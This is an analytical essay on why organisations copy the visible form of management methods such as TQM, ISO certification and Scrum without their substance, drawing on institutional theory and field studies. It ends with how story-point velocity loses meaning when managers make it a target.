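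Programmers have objected to the metaphor too. *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* (2025) points out that cargo cults began well before the Second World War and expected ships more often than planes. It also calls the metaphor inconsistent, because Feynman's cargo-cult science cannot work, whereas "cargo-cult programming" usually means code that works but contains pieces its author doesn't understand. On one popular technology forum, people have applied the phrase to things as different as layoffs and updating a copyright year.

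The metaphor also misleads about organisations by suggesting that people who perform a ritual get nothing from it. The anthropologist Peter Worsley argued that the Melanesian movements united villages that had been hostile to one another, and Lindstrom notes that some became churches or political organisations. An outsider who only checked whether planes arrived would have missed these effects. A meeting at a firm that seems pointless may likewise achieve something other than its stated purpose.

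Without the metaphor, "cargo-cult adoption" is a testable claim that a method worked somewhere, that it depended on a particular condition, and that the copier has the visible parts but lacks that condition. A critic has to name the missing condition to explain why the method failed, rather than just say that it did.

### How a method becomes a credential

Suppose a maker of car parts halves its defects. Its machinists chart every fault, meet weekly to trace the causes, and can stop a machine without asking permission. Managers act on the machinists' reports. A visiting consultant can see the charts and the meetings, but would need months to learn how managers react to bad news. The consultant therefore writes a guide that recommends charts, weekly meetings and a director of quality.

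Other firms follow the guide. Their customers can't inspect every supplier, so an industry body offers a certificate to firms that have the charts, the meetings and the director. The certificate is now a proxy for good management, and it becomes a target when large customers stop buying from firms without one. A supplier can get the certificate in a few months by appointing a director and booking a room for the meetings, while still reprimanding any machinist who stops a machine. Daily work doesn't change, and the defects continue.

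Organisations can copy the visible parts of a framework without anyone being foolish or dishonest. Consultants write down what can be written down, and customers need some way to choose.

Real quality programmes show a similar gap. Total quality management (TQM) is an approach to continuous improvement that usually involves measurement, teamwork and giving workers more say. *What Bandwagons Bring* (Staw and Epstein, 2000) describes how George Easton and Jarrell looked for American firms that practised TQM in the 1990s. They searched for outward signs, such as annual reports that mentioned quality training, vice-presidents with "quality" in their titles, and links to a national quality award. They approached 207 firms that seemed to have a programme, of which 14 declined to take part and 17 had no programme. Easton, a former examiner for the award, interviewed a senior manager at each of the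 other 176, and the researchers judged the effort inadequate at 53.

Of the 193 firms that could be assessed, 70 (36 per cent) had the signs of TQM without a serious programme. The true share may be higher, because Easton usually interviewed the executive in charge of quality, who had reason to describe the programme favourably.

### Theories of why form and work drift apart

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained why an organisation might keep a structure that doesn't help it work. They distinguished formal structure, meaning the departments, posts, policies and programmes on paper, from what people do each day. They argued that many formal structures spread because society has come to regard them as the proper way to run things, whereas earlier theorists had mostly assumed that they spread because they coordinate complicated work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan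 called these beliefs myths because people take them for granted without checking whether the structures improve the work.

An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, meaning outsiders accept it as proper and competent. Banks, customers and governments are then more willing to support it. For example, Meyer and Rowan suggest that an economic forecast can reassure investors even if nobody reads it. If a project fails, its managers can also show that they followed sound procedure.

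General rules often fit particular jobs badly, so some work would suffer if managers enforced the official procedure everywhere. If they inspected closely, they would create a public record of the poor fit. They could reject the procedure and lose the support it brings, or admit that it doesn't work and look worse. Meyer and Rowan expected most managers to choose decoupling instead, in which the formal structure stays in place, staff do the job as they see fit, and everyone avoids looking closely at the difference.

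Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling, the separation of an organisation's formal structure from its daily work, as fraud. Staff who feel committed to the organisation often make things work informally, and trust between colleagues may get better results than inspection. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall.

They expected ceremony to matter most where results are hard to judge. A buyer can inspect a car, but nobody can inspect a school leaver's education in the same way, so schools depend more on having approved courses and qualified teachers. Software falls between the two. Users notice when a program crashes but can't see whether the next programmer will be able to change it safely.

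In their 1983 article *The iron cage revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in the same field grow so alike, and described three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from those with power over the organisation, as when a government buys only from certified suppliers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, as when executives who don't know what works copy a firm that seems to be doing well. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods in training and carry them from job to job. In each case, executives can be acting sensibly, yet their attempts to change their organisations make those organisations more similar.

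Similarity alone doesn't show that a practice is ceremonial, since firms would also converge on a method that worked. The pressures to adopt it suggest other evidence to look for. For instance, firms that adopted a method because a buyer required it should stop using it if the buyer drops the requirement, unless they have since found it useful.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell extended the theory in a 2012 review. They used the term policy-practice decoupling for the situation Meyer and Rowan described, in which staff don't really follow the official practice. They argued that staff may also follow a practice faithfully even though it does little for the organisation's goal, and called this means-ends decoupling. For example, a hospital might train every nurse in a quality method, hold all the meetings and complete all the forms, yet have as many infections as before.

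Bromley and Powell expected means-ends decoupling to become more common as regulators and funders demanded more proof that organisations do what they promise. Inspection can make staff follow a practice without making it useful. This may even make things worse, because staff then spend time on a useless practice that would have taken little time if it had existed only on paper.

### What total quality management did for hospitals and large firms

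In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) tested these ideas on more than 2,700 American hospitals, using a survey and existing records of how the hospitals had introduced TQM and what followed. Early adopters tended to adapt TQM to their own needs and become more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by using the version that had become standard. The researchers measured legitimacy by the rating each hospital received from a national accreditation body, as Staw and Epstein explain.

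This is good evidence that the same label can cover different practices. It also suggests that a method's reputation may outlast its benefits because later adopters copy the standard form while citing results from early hospitals that fitted the method to a problem. But the hospitals chose when to adopt, so the early adopters may already have been better managed. Accreditors also had unusual power over hospitals, which could not safely ignore them.

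Staw and Epstein therefore studied the 100 largest American industrial corporations, across 25 industries, for which they had data. They counted newspaper and magazine articles that linked each firm with quality programmes, work teams or employee empowerment, and adjusted the count for the firm's size. They also calculated the share of each firm's total coverage that concerned these techniques. To identify firms that had put a technique into practice, they used Easton and Jarrell's list, which included 36 of the 100.

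The researchers measured financial performance as an average of returns on sales, assets and equity, and took reputation from *Fortune* magazine's annual survey of executives, outside directors and analysts. They looked at changes over three to five years, allowing for each firm's size and performance.

| Result by 1995 | Firms with more press coverage of the techniques | Firms with a TQM programme |
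|---|---|---|
| Change in financial performance | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Change in reputation | Better | Better |
| Change in chief executive's salary and bonus | Higher | Higher |
| Chief executive's long-term pay, such as share options | No significant difference | No significant difference |

A total quality management (TQM) programme was associated with a reputation score about 0.35 points higher, where the average was 6.67 and the standard deviation 0.88. Press coverage added to reputation even after controlling for whether a firm had a programme, so firms gained from being known for these techniques as well as from using them. Outsiders also rated the firms as more innovative and better managed. A firm's financial performance had little detectable effect on its chief executive's pay.

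The reputation result is fairly convincing because Staw and Epstein controlled for how admired each firm already was. Still, a skilled publicity department might bring a firm both more coverage of its management and more admiration.

The performance result doesn't show that TQM was useless. The estimated effect of TQM on performance between 1991 and 1995 was 0.16, with a standard error of 0.18, on a scale where firms had a standard deviation of 0.94. The data are therefore compatible with effects from a modest loss to a substantial gain of about half a standard deviation. Easton and Jarrell's own study, of all 108 firms on their list, found that performance improved, and more so in firms with more advanced programmes. The evidence does support the claim that popular techniques bring admiration whether or not they bring profit.

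### Quality awards, ISO 9000 and capability ratings

Certificates and awards are meant to separate firms that practise a method from those that only talk about it. Examiners for the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, an American government prize, score applicants and visit the most promising. Under ISO 9000, a family of international standards, an auditor checks that a firm has set out its procedures and follows them. The Capability Maturity Model, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed for the US Department of Defense, rated software organisations from level 1 to level 5 by the practices they had in place.

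Austin's distinction between measuring to inform and measuring to motivate applies to all three. A software firm that assesses itself privately to find out where its projects go wrong has good reason to be candid. If it needs a level 3 rating to bid for a contract, it has reason to put forward its best projects, coach the staff whom assessors will interview, and write the missing documents the month before. Its answers are then less reliable, even if the questions are identical. A firm that has used its rating to win work will also find it hard to start being candid again, since an honest assessment could lose it the next contract.

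In a hypothetical market of 100 suppliers, 40 are well run. Before customers pay attention to a certificate, 36 of the well-run firms and 6 of the others hold it, so 86 per cent of certified suppliers are well run. Customers then start to insist on the certificate, and the number of poorly run firms holding it rises from 6 to 42. Now only 36 of the 78 certified suppliers, or 46 per cent, are well run, which is little better than the 40 per cent expected from choosing at random.

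That calculation assumes that the new holders learned nothing from preparing for the audit. If 20 of the 42 became well run while preparing, 72 per cent of certified suppliers would be good. Customers could still infer less from a certificate than they once could, but they would have far more good suppliers to choose from. Whether certification helps therefore depends on how much firms learn in obtaining it, which a count of certificates doesn't measure.

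A strict auditor can catch a supplier whose staff ignore the written procedure, but a supplier whose staff follow a pointless procedure to the letter will pass. To find out that the procedure is pointless, someone would have to compare defects before and after certification, which takes longer than an audit and may embarrass everyone who recommended certification.

### When copying is rational

Copying a method for appearances can be profitable. If a certificate costs a supplier $40,000 a year and wins it contracts that earn $200,000, the supplier should get one even if nothing changes on the factory floor. Meyer and Rowan go further and argue that conforming organisations are more likely to survive, and by that standard many adoptions dismissed as cargo cults succeed.

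Certification may help one firm without helping the industry, though. Suppose the contracts would have gone to some supplier anyway. The first firm to be certified takes business from its rivals, and the rivals get certified to win it back. Eventually they all pay $40,000 a year to share the same contracts, and no single firm can stop without losing work.

Adopting a popular framework may be rational for an executive but bad for the firm. Staw and Epstein found that chief executives of firms that the press associated with popular management techniques received larger rises in salary and bonus, although the firms showed no detectable gain in profit. An executive who expects to leave in three years has good reason to introduce an admired method but little reason to stay for the slow work of adapting it to the firm. The executive may sincerely have come to treat the adoption itself as the improvement.

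Copying can also reduce the work of searching for an answer. Staw and Epstein cite James March and Johan Olsen, two theorists of decision-making, on organisations that face unclear problems and poorly understood technology. Such an organisation might do well to borrow what others do instead of working everything out for itself. If it can't tell which parts of a method matter, it should probably copy all of them, including some that turn out to be useless.

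Beginners also have a reason to copy the visible parts of a framework first, since doing so may be an early stage of becoming competent at it. People learning to cook follow a recipe before they understand what each step does, and they learn little about the dish if they skip the dull steps on the first attempt. Similarly, a new team may need to hold a meeting for some weeks before it finds out what the meeting is for.

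The argument is sound, but it excuses only people who are still learning. McConnell accepts that an organisation with a careful process may do badly at first, and says it succeeds because each attempt improves on the last. His imposters defend a practice by saying that they have always done it or that company standards require it. A beginner and an imposter can look identical in the first month. After a year, the beginner should have dropped or changed some part of the method based on the team's experience with it, and should be able to explain why.

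## Scrum adopted in form without its working principles

Scrum is a useful case for telling beginners from imposters because its inventors wrote down the purpose of each visible part. Ken Schwaber and Jeff Sutherland, two American software developers, worked out the framework in the early 1990s and first presented it together in 1995. Their *2020 Scrum Guide* defines the current version. Scrum is for small teams whose work is too complex to plan fully in advance.

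### How Scrum works

A Scrum team usually has ten people or fewer, in three roles, and nobody ranks above anyone else. The product owner decides what the team should work on first and is accountable for the value of the result. The developers do the work and decide among themselves how to do it. The Scrum master coaches the team and removes obstacles.

The team's product backlog lists everything that might improve the product, in order of priority. Its sprint backlog contains the goal, the chosen items and the plan for the current sprint, a cycle of a month or less. By the end of each sprint, the team should have produced an increment, a usable addition to the product that meets a written quality standard called the definition of done.

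The sprint contains four meetings, with these time limits for a one-month sprint:

| Meeting | Time limit | What should come out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint planning | 8 hours | A goal for the sprint and a plan for reaching it |
| Daily Scrum | 15 minutes | The developers' plan for the next day |
| Sprint review | 4 hours | Reactions from users and other stakeholders, and a decision about what to do next |
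| Sprint retrospective | 3 hours | Changes to how the team works |

For example, a team building a hospital booking system might add a calendar in its first sprint. At the review, two receptionists try it and find that they can't book a patient who has no email address. The product owner moves this problem to the top of the product backlog, ahead of the reminders the team had meant to build next. At the retrospective, the developers realise that they could have found the problem weeks earlier, and they arrange to sit with a receptionist during the next sprint. The meetings are useful because the team changes the product after the review and its way of working after the retrospective. The Scrum Guide states that "Inspection without adaptation is considered pointless."

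Schwaber and Sutherland were also among the 17 developers who published *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (Beck, Beedle and colleagues, 2001), a short statement of shared values. The group valued people and their interactions above processes and tools, working software above full documentation, collaboration with customers above negotiating contracts, and responding to change above following a plan. Under the twelve principles behind the Agile Manifesto, teams should deliver working software every few weeks or months and treat it as the main measure of progress, and business people and developers should work together daily. The manifesto contains no job titles or timetable of meetings, so a firm can keep to Scrum's timetable while ignoring all of the manifesto's values and principles.

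### How the meetings survive without their purpose

Two field studies show how teams adopt Scrum's form without its working principles. *A Theory of Scrum Team Effectiveness* (Verwijs and Russo, 2023) draws on 13 case studies from 2014 to 2019, in organisations ranging from small software firms to a retailer with more than 10,000 staff. Verwijs and Russo observed more than 150 meetings. *What Do Practitioners Vary in Using Scrum?* (Diebold, Ostberg and colleagues, 2015) is based on interviews with one person at each of ten German companies.

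The daily Scrum easily turns into a status report. A developer might find, for example, that a payment company has changed its system. If the meeting works well, she mentions the change and a colleague puts off another task to help. If her boss runs the meeting, she may just say she is making progress and hope to catch up the next day. Verwijs and Russo heard people say little more than that they had been busy the day before and expected to be busy again. The pressure to report progress comes from managers who want to know whether people are on schedule, and it is hardest to resist when the manager is also the Scrum master. At two of the companies that Diebold and colleagues studied, the Scrum master was also the project leader or team leader.

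Slides can replace a working product at the review. In three of the 13 cases, Verwijs and Russo found teams that never invited stakeholders. Teams that seldom released software often showed slides or a list of changes, which nobody can try out. By contrast, one product owner set up four stations where visitors used the new features and left comments on postcards. A manager whose superiors expect steady progress has reason to prefer slides, because it is embarrassing when a user gets stuck in front of everyone. Two of the German companies handled this risk sensibly by holding an internal review before the one with the customer.

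Verwijs and Russo also saw teams raise the same problems in repeated retrospectives and decide on actions that nobody carried out. The pressure here comes from managers who want to keep decisions about tools, staff and suppliers for themselves. In one case, teams often had to wait for an outside supplier to install new versions of their software before they could test them. A team in that position can't renegotiate the supplier's contract, however often it raises the delay in retrospectives.

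Finally, a company can run sprints inside a fixed yearly plan. Annual budgets and contracts encourage this, because executives and customers want to know in January what they will get by December. If a steering committee has approved 24 features, two for each month, and users ignore the first two, a product owner with the authority to change the plan would drop the features that depend on them. If the product owner lacks that authority, the team builds all 24, and the sprints only divide the plan into shorter periods. One Scrum master told Verwijs and Russo that the product owners in that organisation "have no autonomy" and pass on what others tell them to do. A fixed date is not a problem in itself, because a team facing a new law on 1 January, for example, can keep the date and change what it delivers.

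Software can also fail to reach users even when each sprint ends on time. Teams generally released to stakeholders at least once a sprint in only three of the 13 cases. Most of the others released to an internal test system, and their users got a new version once a quarter or less often.

The US Department of Defense had similar trouble with its software projects, nearly all of which were labeled agile. *Detecting Agile BS* (2018), a draft guide from the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the department, uses the term "agile-scrum-fall" for traditional development presented as agile. The ending comes from "waterfall", the older practice of finishing each stage of a project before starting the next. The guide's first warning sign is that no developer talks to the software's users or watches them at work, and a commanding officer counts as a user only if she uses the software.

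The board also suggests asking a team what it learned in its last three sprints and what it did about it. It lists waiting for management's approval as one of the wrong answers. It also suggests asking who the users are, and then "Can we talk to them?" A contractor can prepare a good answer about who the users are, but it is harder to fake a conversation with a satisfied user.

In each of these examples, the firm has kept the meeting but withheld the authority to act on its conclusions. Any charge of cargo-cult adoption requires a specific missing condition like this one.

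### How common form-only Scrum is

All ten German companies departed from Scrum in some way. Only half had a standard product owner, only one team had a proper definition of done, and one company held no retrospectives. Some departures had good reasons. At a company with four employees, for example, a developer doubled as product owner. Others were left over from an older hierarchy. At one company, the product owner, the architect and the project leader chose the developers' work.

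Counting departures from Scrum's rules overstates the problem, because a team that skips a daily meeting when it has nothing to discuss may be adapting sensibly. Even a team that holds every meeting on time may be following the routine without applying the principles behind it. Diebold and colleagues quote Schwaber's estimate that about 75 per cent of companies that claim to use Scrum do not really use it, but they give no data for it.

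The share of organisations that use Scrum also depends on what is counted. The textbook chapter *Agile (Adaptive) Project Management* reports that 66 per cent of respondents named Scrum in the 2021 State of Agile survey, which the software company Digital.ai runs. Verwijs and Russo cite 81 per cent for the same year, but that includes hybrids of Scrum and other methods. Breeze's *Agile and Scrum statistics you need to know (2026)* reports that 63 per cent of those who use agile methods at team level use Scrum, though this figure appears to come from the 2024 survey.

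The 2025 survey no longer included the question. According to a summary on Scrum.org, *18th State of Agile Report* (2025), 74 per cent of organisations used hybrid or home-made models. Only 13 per cent said agile methods were fully embedded across the business, and only 15 per cent of business leaders took a meaningful part in them.

These figures are consistent with teams holding agile meetings while the rest of the firm works as before. But Knowles (2025), in *AI-driven software delivery reshapes Agile practices worldwide*, reports that the survey had only about 350 respondents, mostly agile coaches and consultants from organisations with more than 20,000 employees. They know agile well, but they are paid by firms that still need help with it.

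### What effective Scrum teams have in common

After their case studies, Verwijs and Russo surveyed 4,940 people in 1,978 Scrum teams. They defined an effective team as one with good morale and satisfied stakeholders, and tested whether five factors could explain a team's effectiveness: management support, team autonomy, continuous improvement, concern for stakeholders, and responsiveness, which mainly means releasing software often.

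The figures in parentheses are standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.5 means that a team one standard deviation higher on one factor tends to be half a standard deviation higher on the other, if the other factors in the model stay the same. Management support was associated with autonomy (0.43), autonomy with continuous improvement (0.66), and continuous improvement with concern for stakeholders (0.55). Effectiveness was associated with concern for stakeholders (0.51) and responsiveness (0.40).

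This order fits the field examples, in which teams without authority could not act on what they learned. The model accounted for 76 per cent of the differences in effectiveness between teams, but that figure is probably inflated. Team members both rated the five factors and estimated their stakeholders' satisfaction, and 69 per cent of the teams had only one respondent. Someone who likes their team may give it high marks for everything. The survey was also taken at a single point in time, so the effect may run the other way, with managers giving more freedom to teams that were already doing well.

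Other studies also point to management, though with weaker evidence. In *Agile Culture Clash*, Neumann, Kuchel and colleagues (2024) asked 92 people, most with agile experience, to rate the importance of 15 possible problems. About 70 per cent gave the highest rating to managers expecting employees to change without living by agile values themselves, and 60 per cent gave it to organisational structures that prevent agile work. These ratings don't show how many firms have each problem. *Psychological Antecedents to Emergence of Team Autonomy in Agile Scrum Teams* (2024) concludes that supportive leaders can offset the harm a hierarchy does to a team's autonomy.

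Adopting the form first can sometimes help. Verwijs and Russo saw some teams become more concerned with stakeholders after they began inviting more of them to reviews. Mookadam and Hanslo (2025), in *Employee Performance when Implementing Agile Practices in an IT Workforce*, interviewed 17 practitioners in South Africa, all of whom used daily meetings and sprint planning. The practitioners said agile meetings helped them track progress, spot problems and communicate. Mookadam and Hanslo did not compare these practitioners' work with that of teams without such meetings.

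### Why the choice of scaling framework made little difference

Scrum describes how one team works, and several scaling frameworks offer ways for large companies to coordinate dozens of teams. The most popular, the Scaled Agile Framework (SAFe), adds many roles and further layers of planning above the team. Large-Scale Scrum (LeSS) has up to eight teams share one product owner and one backlog. In Scrum of Scrums, each team sends a member to a second daily meeting.

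Verwijs and Russo (2023), in *Do Agile Scaling Approaches Make A Difference?*, compared these frameworks with home-made approaches and with no scaling framework at all. They surveyed 15,078 members of 4,013 agile teams, and this time they also asked 1,841 stakeholders of 529 of those teams. The table gives the standardised coefficients after they allowed for the size of the organisation:

| Measure | Rated by | Significant coefficients for scaling frameworks | Coefficient for team's experience |
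|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Team | −0.042 and −0.032 | 0.594 |
| Concern for stakeholders | Team | −0.046, −0.029 and 0.057 | 0.604 |
| Continuous improvement | Team | None | 0.686 |
| Autonomy | Team | −0.070 and −0.060 | 0.571 |
| Management support | Team | 0.042 and 0.060 | 0.533 |
| Overall effectiveness | Team | None | 0.618 |
| Satisfaction with value | Stakeholders | 0.133 | 0.284 |
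| Satisfaction with responsiveness | Stakeholders | None | 0.213 |
| Satisfaction with release frequency | Stakeholders | None | 0.275 |

The lowest coefficient, −0.070, was for SAFe and autonomy. Because a team either uses SAFe or doesn't, the gap between the two kinds of team is larger than the coefficient. If a quarter of the teams used SAFe, for instance, they would have scored about 0.16 standard deviations lower on autonomy than teams without a scaling framework, which is still a small gap. The 0.133 is for a mixed group of less common frameworks, so it doesn't help a firm choose one.

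A team's experience with agile methods mattered far more, but part of this result may also come from teams rating themselves too generously. The researchers measured experience by asking members whether they considered their team very experienced. The coefficients for experience were 0.53 to 0.69 when the team rated the results, but 0.21 to 0.28 when stakeholders did.

Verwijs and Russo suggest that firms can adopt any of the frameworks superficially, by changing labels and roles but not behaviour. They had seen teams use the word "stakeholder" for an internal project manager who never met users, and teams count installing software on a test system as a release, although real users got a new version once a year. Their data are consistent with this explanation, but they didn't measure how closely each team followed its framework, so the frameworks might also work about equally well when teams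 follow them. The study also doesn't show whether Scrum itself helps, because every team in it used some agile method.

### Whether failures are "not real Scrum"

Advocates of Scrum often respond to a failure by denying that the team was using Scrum. The Scrum Guide supports them, saying that a firm can adopt only parts of the framework but that "the result is not Scrum". This reply can be fair. If patients in a drug trial don't take their pills, their illness doesn't show that the drug is useless. A firm that keeps stakeholders out of its reviews has likewise left out something the guide clearly prescribes.

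Critics object that this makes the claim for Scrum untestable. Advocates credit Scrum when a project succeeds, and when one fails, they can nearly always find a rule that the team broke. All ten of the German companies had broken at least one. The guide also holds the team accountable for a valuable, useful increment every sprint, and if a team counts as using Scrum only when it produces something valuable, then Scrum works by definition.

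The definition of Scrum has also changed. Diebold and colleagues used an earlier edition of the guide, in which developers answered three set questions at the daily meeting, and recorded any further discussion as a variation. The 2020 edition lets developers run the meeting however they like, as long as it focuses on the sprint goal and produces a plan for the next day. The list of revisions on the Scrum Guides website calls this edition "even less prescriptive", although the guide itself calls the framework "immutable". A discussion that departed from Scrum under the earlier edition could therefore be proper Scrum under the 2020 one.

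A separate criticism is that Scrum is easy to misuse. A company can put all the meetings in the calendar within a week, but managers lose power when teams decide what to build and when to release it. A Scrum master who is supposed to remove obstacles may also have no authority over the managers who create them.

Advocates could accept this criticism and still be right about full Scrum. Suppose 100 firms adopt it. In 25 of them, managers hand over authority along with adopting the meetings, and the firms get 20 per cent more done. The other 75 adopt only the meetings and get 2 per cent less done. The average gain is 3.5 per cent. If the meetings instead reduce output at those 75 firms by 8 per cent, the average firm ends up 1 per cent worse off. An executive who can't tell which group the firm will join should care about the average, however well Scrum works in the 25.

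To test the advocates' claim, researchers would have to record how closely teams follow Scrum before anyone knows how their projects turn out. Software can do part of this. In *ScrumLint*, Matthies, Kowark and colleagues (2016) describe a tool they built to search code and task records for departures from agile practice, such as a task that appears in one sprint backlog after another. They used it on a university course with 40 students. Such records can't show whether users came to a review or whether anyone listened to them, so someone would also have to attend the meetings. Users, rather than the team, should judge how the projects turned out.

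Even then, well-managed firms might be more likely both to follow Scrum and to write good software. A large company could separate Scrum's effect from that of good management by randomly assigning similar teams to four groups. One group would carry on as before, one would get Scrum's meetings and job titles, one would get the authority to choose its work and release it to users, and one would get both.

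If the teams with both authority and Scrum's meetings did clearly better after a year than those with authority alone, the advocates could say that the meetings helped. If the two groups did equally well, the company could keep the authority and drop the meetings. The researchers should also count how often managers took the authority back. If this happened more often in teams that held the meetings, the critics would have good evidence that Scrum makes misuse more likely.

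## How velocity and story points lose their meaning as targets

Managers often look at a Scrum team's velocity, the number of story points it completes in a sprint, to see whether the team is improving. The Scrum Guide mentions neither velocity nor story points, but many Scrum teams plan with both. Velocity can help a team predict how much it will finish, but it is unusually easy to game as a target because the people who do the work also decide how much work a point represents.

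### What a story point is

A story is a short description of something the software should do for a user, such as letting a patient cancel an appointment. Story points are a team's own relative measure of the effort a story will take. *A deep learning model for estimating story points* (2016) explains that a two-point story should take twice as much effort as a one-point story, and that the whole team usually makes the estimate. Many teams use Planning Poker, in which each developer chooses a number and those who chose the highest and lowest explain why. The numbers usually come from a scale with widening gaps, such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13.

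Story points began as units of time. Ron Jeffries, an early practitioner of the agile method Extreme Programming, recalls that teams used to estimate in "ideal days", the time two programmers would need without interruptions. Real work took about three times as long, and stakeholders kept asking why a day's work took three days, so the teams started calling the units points. Shore's *Pair-Hours vs. Points* gives a similar account of a team whose customers asked why six programmers had done only 30 hours of work in three weeks. The new name ended these questions, but it also left outsiders with nothing to check the unit against.

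### How velocity forecasts a team's work

A team's past velocity gives it a rough idea of how much it can finish next. In his 2014 NDC Oslo talk *Agile Metrics*, Michael Norton, then an engineering director at Groupon, compared two teams over four sprints. One completes 10, 11, 9 and 10 points, and the other 7, 14, 6 and 10. Both average 10 points over the last three sprints, but the standard deviations over all four are 0.7 and 3.1. Norton would forecast roughly 9 to 11 points for the first team's next sprint and 7 to 13 for the second's.

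Suppose a team has a backlog of 40 similar stories and estimates each at 3 points, for a total of 120. It finishes 10 stories a sprint, so its velocity is 30 points a sprint and it should need 120/30 = 4 sprints. The size of a point doesn't matter as long as the backlog and the velocity use the same size. If the team had estimated every story at 6 points, it would have divided 240 by 60 and got the same answer.

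A manager then tells the team to raise its velocity. The team scores new urgent requests at 5 points each, although they are the same size as the earlier stories, and finishes ten of them in the next sprint. Velocity rises 67 per cent to 50, but the team has completed ten stories, as before. The original 40 stories are still waiting at 3 points each. Dividing their 120 points by 50 gives a forecast of 2.4 sprints, but they still take 4 because the team completes ten stories per sprint.

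| Situation | Points in the backlog | Velocity | Predicted sprints | Actual sprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stories scored at 3 | 120 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| New stories scored at 5, old backlog left at 3 | 120 | 50 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Old backlog also rescored at 5 | 200 | 50 | 4 | 4 |

With two-week sprints, the firm might promise customers the software in five weeks and deliver it in eight. Re-estimating the old backlog corrects the forecast, but only until the manager asks for another increase in velocity.

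The same error can arise without a target. Wible's *Stop Re-estimating Your Stories Every Iteration* describes a team that re-estimates its stories just before starting them. By then the team knows more about the details, and the estimates tend to grow. Each sprint it finishes 40 points by the new estimates, but those stories were only 30 points in the backlog. With 120 points left in the backlog, the firm expects to need three more sprints but will need four.

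### How estimates drift upwards

Story points can inflate without anyone lying. In Mountain Goat Software's *How to Prevent Estimate Inflation*, the agile trainer Mike Cohn describes a team that can't decide whether a story is a 3 or a 5. Someone remembers that management wants a higher velocity, and the team settles on 5. A week or two later, another story seems a little bigger than that 5, so the team calls it an 8. Estimates drift quickly because the scale has gaps, so a team that wants to go above 3 has to go to 5. Cohn recommends comparing each new story with at least two older ones, which makes the drift easier to notice.

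Velocity can inflate within weeks when a team is pushed to raise it. Joshua Kerievsky, who founded the consultancy Industrial Logic, had coached a 25-person team in Florida that had shipped excellent software ahead of schedule. Its velocity had stayed at around 52 until 2004, when its director urged it to go faster. Within weeks, velocity was in the high 80s. A colleague explained to Kerievsky that "if you sneeze, you get a story point". The team was experienced and well trained, so ignorance of how to use points doesn't explain the jump.

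Inflating an estimate is gaming, not falsification, because a point has no true value to misreport. The team did finish stories that it had scored at 50 points. Kerievsky also found falsification, at a start-up in 2008. A product manager admitted that her team had made up the velocity charts on its walls because it knew he was visiting and hoped he would praise the team to management. The team actually planned by gut feeling, which she said worked well.

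### Other ways to raise velocity, and what they cost later

Stefan Wolpers, who trains Scrum masters, asks his students how a team could report a rising velocity without working more. *Gaming Velocity* (2024) sorts their suggestions into 13 groups, including inventing tasks and quietly lengthening the sprint. Some methods do little harm beyond making the velocity figure misleading, but others damage the software.

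Splitting a story is often good practice, since small pieces are easier to test and release. But a team can also split an 8-point story into pieces worth 3, 3 and 5, and earn 11 points for the same work. Splitting does harm when the pieces are useless on their own. For example, a team might finish the screen for cancelling an appointment in one sprint and the code that cancels it two sprints later. The team earns points for the screen right away, but patients can't use it until the code is ready.

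A team can also lower the quality standard in its definition of done. *Faking Agile Metrics or Cooking the Agile Books* (2019), an earlier list from the same exercise, includes accepting a story with known bugs and creating a new item to fix them. If the story was worth 5 points and the fix earns another 3, the team gets 8 points for work it had estimated at 5. The product owner thinks the feature is finished and may promise it to a customer. The developer who fixes the bugs weeks later has to relearn how the code behaves.

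Choosing easy items can raise velocity because estimates are uneven. If they were accurate, harder stories would earn enough extra points that the choice wouldn't matter. *Combining Data Analytics with Team Feedback to Improve the Estimation Process* (Vetrò, Dürre et al., 2018) examined four projects at a German web company. In two of them, middle-sized stories took more hours per point than other stories. A team that noticed this could raise its velocity by avoiding them. Those stories would stay in the backlog and take longer than the team's velocity predicted, and the team would discover the difficult problems when it had the least time to deal with them.

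Putting off tests and repairs does the most damage. Jeffries says that a team under pressure skimps on tests and code quality, ships more defects, and then slows down because it has to fix them in code that is now harder to change. Suppose the team with ten 3-point stories a sprint stops testing and can now finish 12, but each untested sprint leaves faults that take up another 10 per cent of the team's time in every later sprint.

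| Sprint | New stories finished | Running total | Running total with testing | Velocity if repairs earn no points | Velocity if repairs earn points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 10 | 36.0 | 36 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 22.8 | 20 | 32.4 | 36 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 32.4 | 30 | 28.8 | 36 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 40.8 | 40 | 25.2 | 36 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 48.0 | 50 | 21.6 | 36 |

The team is ahead for four sprints and behind from the fifth. If repairs earn no points, the manager can see velocity fall below its original 30 in the third sprint. If repairs do earn points, velocity stays at 36, and the manager sees a lasting 20 per cent improvement while users get fewer new features every sprint. A manager who rewards the team after the second sprint does so before the shortcut's harm is visible.

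Some managers judge a team by the share of its planned points that it completes, a ratio given in *The Connections Between Group Maturity, Software Development Velocity and Planning Effectiveness* (2019). A team can raise this figure by committing to less. If it plans 30 points and finishes 27, it scores 90 per cent, but if it plans 20 and finishes them all, it scores 100 per cent for about a quarter less work. It could take on another story when it finishes early, but then it might look as though it had planned badly. Vetrò and colleagues cite the familiar observation that work expands to fill the time available, so the planned work may take up the spare days.

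### Why velocity can't compare teams

Kerievsky heard managers at several companies ask why one team completed 24 points a sprint when another of about the same size completed 12. He got teams to measure their work in different fruits so that he could tell managers they were comparing apples with oranges. The managers' question has no useful answer even if both teams are honest.

Suppose one team knows payment systems well and estimates a certain kind of story at 2 points. Another has never worked on payments and estimates the same story at 6, because it would need three times as long. Both have time for 30 points of work a sprint. The first team finishes 15 stories and the second finishes 5, yet both report a velocity of 30. Both teams estimated honestly, but their velocities don't reflect the difference in skill.

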